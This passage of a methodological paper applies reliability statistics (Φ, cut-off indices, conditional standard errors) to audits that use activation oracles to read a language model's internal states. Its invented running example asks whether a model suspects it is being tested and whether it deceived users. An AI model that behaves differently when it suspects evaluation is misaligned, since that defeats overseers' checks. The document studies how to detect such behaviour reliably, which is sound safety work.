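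| Essays | $E\rho^2$ | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| 300 other candidates from 2000 | .77 | .76 |
| 78 candidates from 2001 | .77 | .53 |

On the 2001 exam, the systems' marks shifted by an average of 1.64 points on a scale from 0 to 15, about five times as much as the examiners' marks did. The size of the shift also depended on the marking method. The systems still ranked candidates about as consistently as before, but a pass mark chosen on the 2000 essays would have meant something different in 2001. An auditor who chooses a cut-off for suspicion on one kind of transcript and applies it to another runs the same risk.

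### Decisions with a cut-off

Audits often end in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to investigate an activation further. For decisions of this kind, Brennan and Michael Kane introduced a version of $\Phi$ in 1977 that depends on the cut-off $\lambda$:

$$\Phi(\lambda) = \frac{\sigma^2_p + (\mu-\lambda)^2}{\sigma^2_p + (\mu-\lambda)^2 + \sigma^2(\Delta)}.$$

The extra term is the squared distance between the average score $\mu$ and the cut-off. If most scores are far from the cut-off, an error of a given size changes few decisions.

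Take the invented variance components from the four-facet study, with three templates, four interpreters and one seed. The universe-score variance is 1.00 and the absolute error variance is 0.258, so $\Phi$ is .79. Suppose the average suspicion rating is 1.5 and the auditor investigates every activation that reaches 3. Then

$$\Phi(3) = \frac{1.00 + 2.25}{1.00 + 2.25 + 0.258} \approx .93.$$

If the cut-off were 1.5, the average, the index would fall to .79. In practice the auditor knows only the sample average, and its squared distance from the cut-off tends to be too large. Brennan corrects for this by subtracting the estimated error variance of the average. Here the correction lowers the index by only about .001.

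A high $\Phi(\lambda)$ can be meaningless. Suppose an oracle gives every activation the same universe score of 1, with the same error variance as before. $\Phi$ is zero, but $\Phi(3)$ is $4/4.258$, or .94, because the oracle consistently scores below the cut-off of 3. Brennan shows that $\Phi$ corrects $\Phi(\lambda)$ for chance, much as kappa corrects plain agreement. A report should therefore give both coefficients.

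Lee and Harris (2025) explain in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that indices like $\Phi(\lambda)$ treat a wrong decision as more serious the further the score is from the cut-off, so $\Phi(\lambda)$ isn't the share of correct decisions either. Other indices count all wrong decisions equally. One is *classification consistency*, the share of objects that get the same decision in two independent repetitions of the measurement.

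If the scores in the example are normally distributed, classification consistency is 92% and kappa is .50. Only 9% of activations reach the cut-off, so most of the agreement is about activations that nobody would investigate. Someone about to act on a flag most needs to know the chance of getting it again. An activation that reaches 3 once has only a 55% chance of reaching it again when the auditor repeats the procedure with new templates, interpreters and seeds.

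### The error of a single description

All of these coefficients describe a set of activations, so an $E\rho^2$ of .83 doesn't mean that a particular description has an 83% chance of being right, or even of recurring. For a single activation, the auditor needs the standard error of its score and a count of how often each claim recurs.

The overall standard error is 0.51 points in the example, but some activations produce much more consistent descriptions than others. For intervals around individual scores, Lee and Harris therefore prefer the *conditional standard error of measurement*, which applies to one object or one score level. They advise examining it near cut-offs in particular. With a single facet, it comes from the activation's own scores $X_{pi}$ under $n$ conditions and their average $\bar X_p$:

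$$\hat\sigma(\Delta_p) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (X_{pi}-\bar X_p)^2}{n(n-1)}}.$$

| Activation | Ratings with six templates | Average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 | 3.0 | 0.26 |
| B | 0, 5, 1, 5, 2, 5 | 3.0 | 0.93 |

The averages are both 3, so they don't show that the descriptions of activation B contradict each other. Estimates from only six conditions are rough, so averaging them over activations with similar scores helps. If the study crosses templates with interpreters, the formula understates the error because descriptions from the same interpreter share that interpreter's quirks. The researcher then has to estimate the variance between templates and between interpreters separately for each activation.

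A standard error applies to the score and not to the individual claims in the text. For those, the auditor can count the descriptions that contain each claim, but the pattern matters as well as the total. Each of these invented claims appears in 9 of 12 descriptions from three templates and four interpreters:

| Claim | Where it appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "The prompt is a test" | All templates with three interpreters, never with the fourth | A blind spot in one interpreter, or an error that the other three share |
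| "The user is a developer" | All interpreters with two templates, one interpreter with the third | Two of the questions may suggest it |
| "The grader is a program" | Two or three templates with every interpreter | Mostly variation between draws |

The auditor should also give the same count for unrelated activations as a baseline.

### Reliability that differs between kinds of activation

Reliability can also vary systematically between groups of objects. Gui divided the essays into three groups by entropy, which here measures how unpredictable an essay's mix of words is.

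| Entropy of the essay | $\Phi$ with all 24 systems | Systems needed for a $\Phi$ of .80 | Average error against examiners' marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | .88 | 12 | 1.63 |
| Middle | .87 | 12 | 1.63 |
| High | .84 | 16 | 1.64 |

The difference between the outer groups is small (.038, 95% interval .002 to .080). When Gui split the essays into equal thirds by entropy alone, the difference was .029 and the interval just included zero. Still, a testing programme that chose 12 systems because 12 were enough for most essays would miss its target on the high-entropy ones. The usual check against examiners' marks wouldn't have revealed this, since the average error was nearly the same in all three groups.

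For activations, the natural groups might be tokens in the user's message and tokens in the reply, or ordinary text and text containing an attack. A report should give $\Phi$ and the error variance for each group the audit covers, since $\Phi$ also depends on how varied the group is. Gui cites the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional guidelines for testing, which require test developers to report standard errors at several score levels unless they have evidence that the error is constant.

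The coefficient must also match the design that the auditor uses. Gui's full set of 24 systems had a $\Phi$ of .76 for candidates who each wrote two essays. The projected $\Phi$ for a single system was only .43, which is a lower bound because the data can't separate the largest interaction from noise. A developer who tests many interpreters and then uses one of them should report the coefficient for a single interpreter.

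### How reliable is reliable enough?

Many researchers want a coefficient of at least .80. Psychologists often credit this figure to Jum Nunnally, who suggested in 1978 that about .80 is enough for basic research but that important decisions about individuals need at least .90. Under Brennan's formulas, the standard error is half the standard deviation of the universe scores when the coefficient is .80, and a third when it is .90.

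Whether half is small enough depends on the decision. Brennan reanalyses a 1988 study in which Maria Llabre and colleagues measured the blood pressure of 40 people and apparently aimed for a $\Phi$ of about .80. They concluded that one reading is enough in a laboratory, but that measuring systolic pressure at home takes at least six. Six home readings have a $\Phi$ of .79 and a standard error of 6.3 mm Hg. That is precise enough to conclude that the true value is above 120 for a person who averages 150, but not for a person who averages 124. Kane similarly notes that an error of an ounce doesn't matter in a bathroom scale but would make a laboratory scale useless for weighing tissue samples.

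The costs of the two kinds of error should therefore decide where an auditor sets her standard. Let $C_F$ be the cost of following up a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of missing a real case. If a claim has probability $P$ of being true, following it up is worthwhile when the expected loss from ignoring it is larger:

$$P\,C_M > (1-P)\,C_F, \qquad\text{or}\qquad P > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a false alarm wastes two hours and missing a real case is as bad as losing 98 hours, an auditor should follow up any claim with more than a 2% chance of being true. If she is deciding whether to publish that a model knowingly deceived its users, and considers a false accusation nine times as bad as staying silent about a real deception, she should be at least 90% sure. Reliability coefficients don't provide the probability $P$ that a claim is true, so she has to estimate it from cases with known answers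 that resemble those in the audit.

The same reasoning applies to the cut-off for suspicion ratings. In the earlier example, with normally distributed scores, a cut-off of 3 misses 25% of the activations whose universe score is really 3 or higher. Lowering the cut-off to 2.5 reduces this to 6%, but the share of activations to investigate rises from 9% to 19%, and about two thirds of the activations flagged will have a universe score below 3. The lower cut-off is suitable for a first screening if the second check takes little effort, but not if every flagged activation is published as a finding without further checks.

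Requiring a minimum coefficient also doesn't protect against errors that all conditions share. In Hardy and Kim's study of mathematics lessons, the 16 models' ratings correlated more with each other than with expert observers' ratings. Combining the models by unanimous vote made their ratings an even worse match for how much students learned. The validity controls therefore belong in the same report as the coefficients.

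### A sample report

Kishore's checklist for studies that use language models as raters includes every prompt wording, how the researcher established that the wordings are equivalent, the model versions and access dates, the sampling settings, the treatment of unusable outputs, and all variance components with intervals. Reports on descriptions of activations also need the source and insertion positions and the software that collected the activations. The example report below is invented and uses the same variance components as before.

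| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The target model represents a suspicion of being tested more strongly in coding benchmarks than in ordinary coding sessions |
| Object of measurement | 100 activations from 100 transcripts, half from benchmarks and half from ordinary sessions |
| Source position | Last token before the reply, layer 24; a second attention implementation gave matching vectors |
| Universe | Any English question that asks how strongly the model suspects a test without suggesting an answer; any seed at temperature 1 |
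| G study design | Activations × 6 templates × 4 activation oracles, with 2 seeds in each combination (4,800 descriptions) |
| Audit design | 3 templates × 4 oracles × 1 seed (12 descriptions per activation) |
| Scorer | Average of two judge models on a scale from 0 to 5 |
| Fixed facets | The four oracles, each at its trained insertion position, and the two judges |

The intervals for the variance components use Satterthwaite's approximation, as Kishore's do:

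| Source | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1.00 | 0.75–1.41 |
| Activation × template | 0.20 | 0.17–0.25 |
| Activation × oracle | 0.30 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Activation × template × oracle | 0.20 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Seeds and remainder | 0.50 | 0.47–0.53 |
| Templates | 0.05 | 0.02–0.77 |
| Oracles | 0.15 | 0.05–2.96 |
| Template × oracle | 0.05 | 0.03–0.13 |

The main results treat the oracles as fixed, since only four exist for this model. The last column shows what would change if they stood for a larger set:

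| Result for the audit design | Oracles fixed | Oracles random |
|---|---|---|
| $E\rho^2$ | .90 | .83 |
| $\Phi$ | .88 | .79 |
| $\Phi(3)$, with an average rating of 1.5 | .96 | .93 |
| Standard error of one activation's score | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Chance that an activation above 3 is above 3 again | 65% | 55% |

The interval for the variance between oracles is so wide that the last column is only a rough guide, especially for $\Phi$. The remaining entries concern the quality of the descriptions:

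| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Empty answers | 3% overall, but 8% for one oracle; excluded from the main analysis, and counting them as 0 lowers $E\rho^2$ by .01 |
| Vague answers | 11%, scored like any other answer |
| No activation | Average rating of 0.9, compared with 1.5 with activations |
| Text only | A language model's ratings of the transcripts correlate at .74 with the oracles' |
| Swapped activation | In 20 pairs with identical words, the benchmark version got the higher rating 16 times |
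| Causal edit | Not attempted |
| Activation 17 | Average rating of 3.4 with its own standard error of 0.6; "this is a test" in 10 of 12 descriptions, compared with 2 of 12 for a typical ordinary session |

This report would support the comparison in its first line, mainly because of the result for swapped activations. It would not support the stronger claim that the model believed it was being tested in transcript 17. The two-standard-error interval around the transcript's score (2.2 to 4.6) includes the cut-off, and nobody has tested whether changing the supposed belief changes what the model does.
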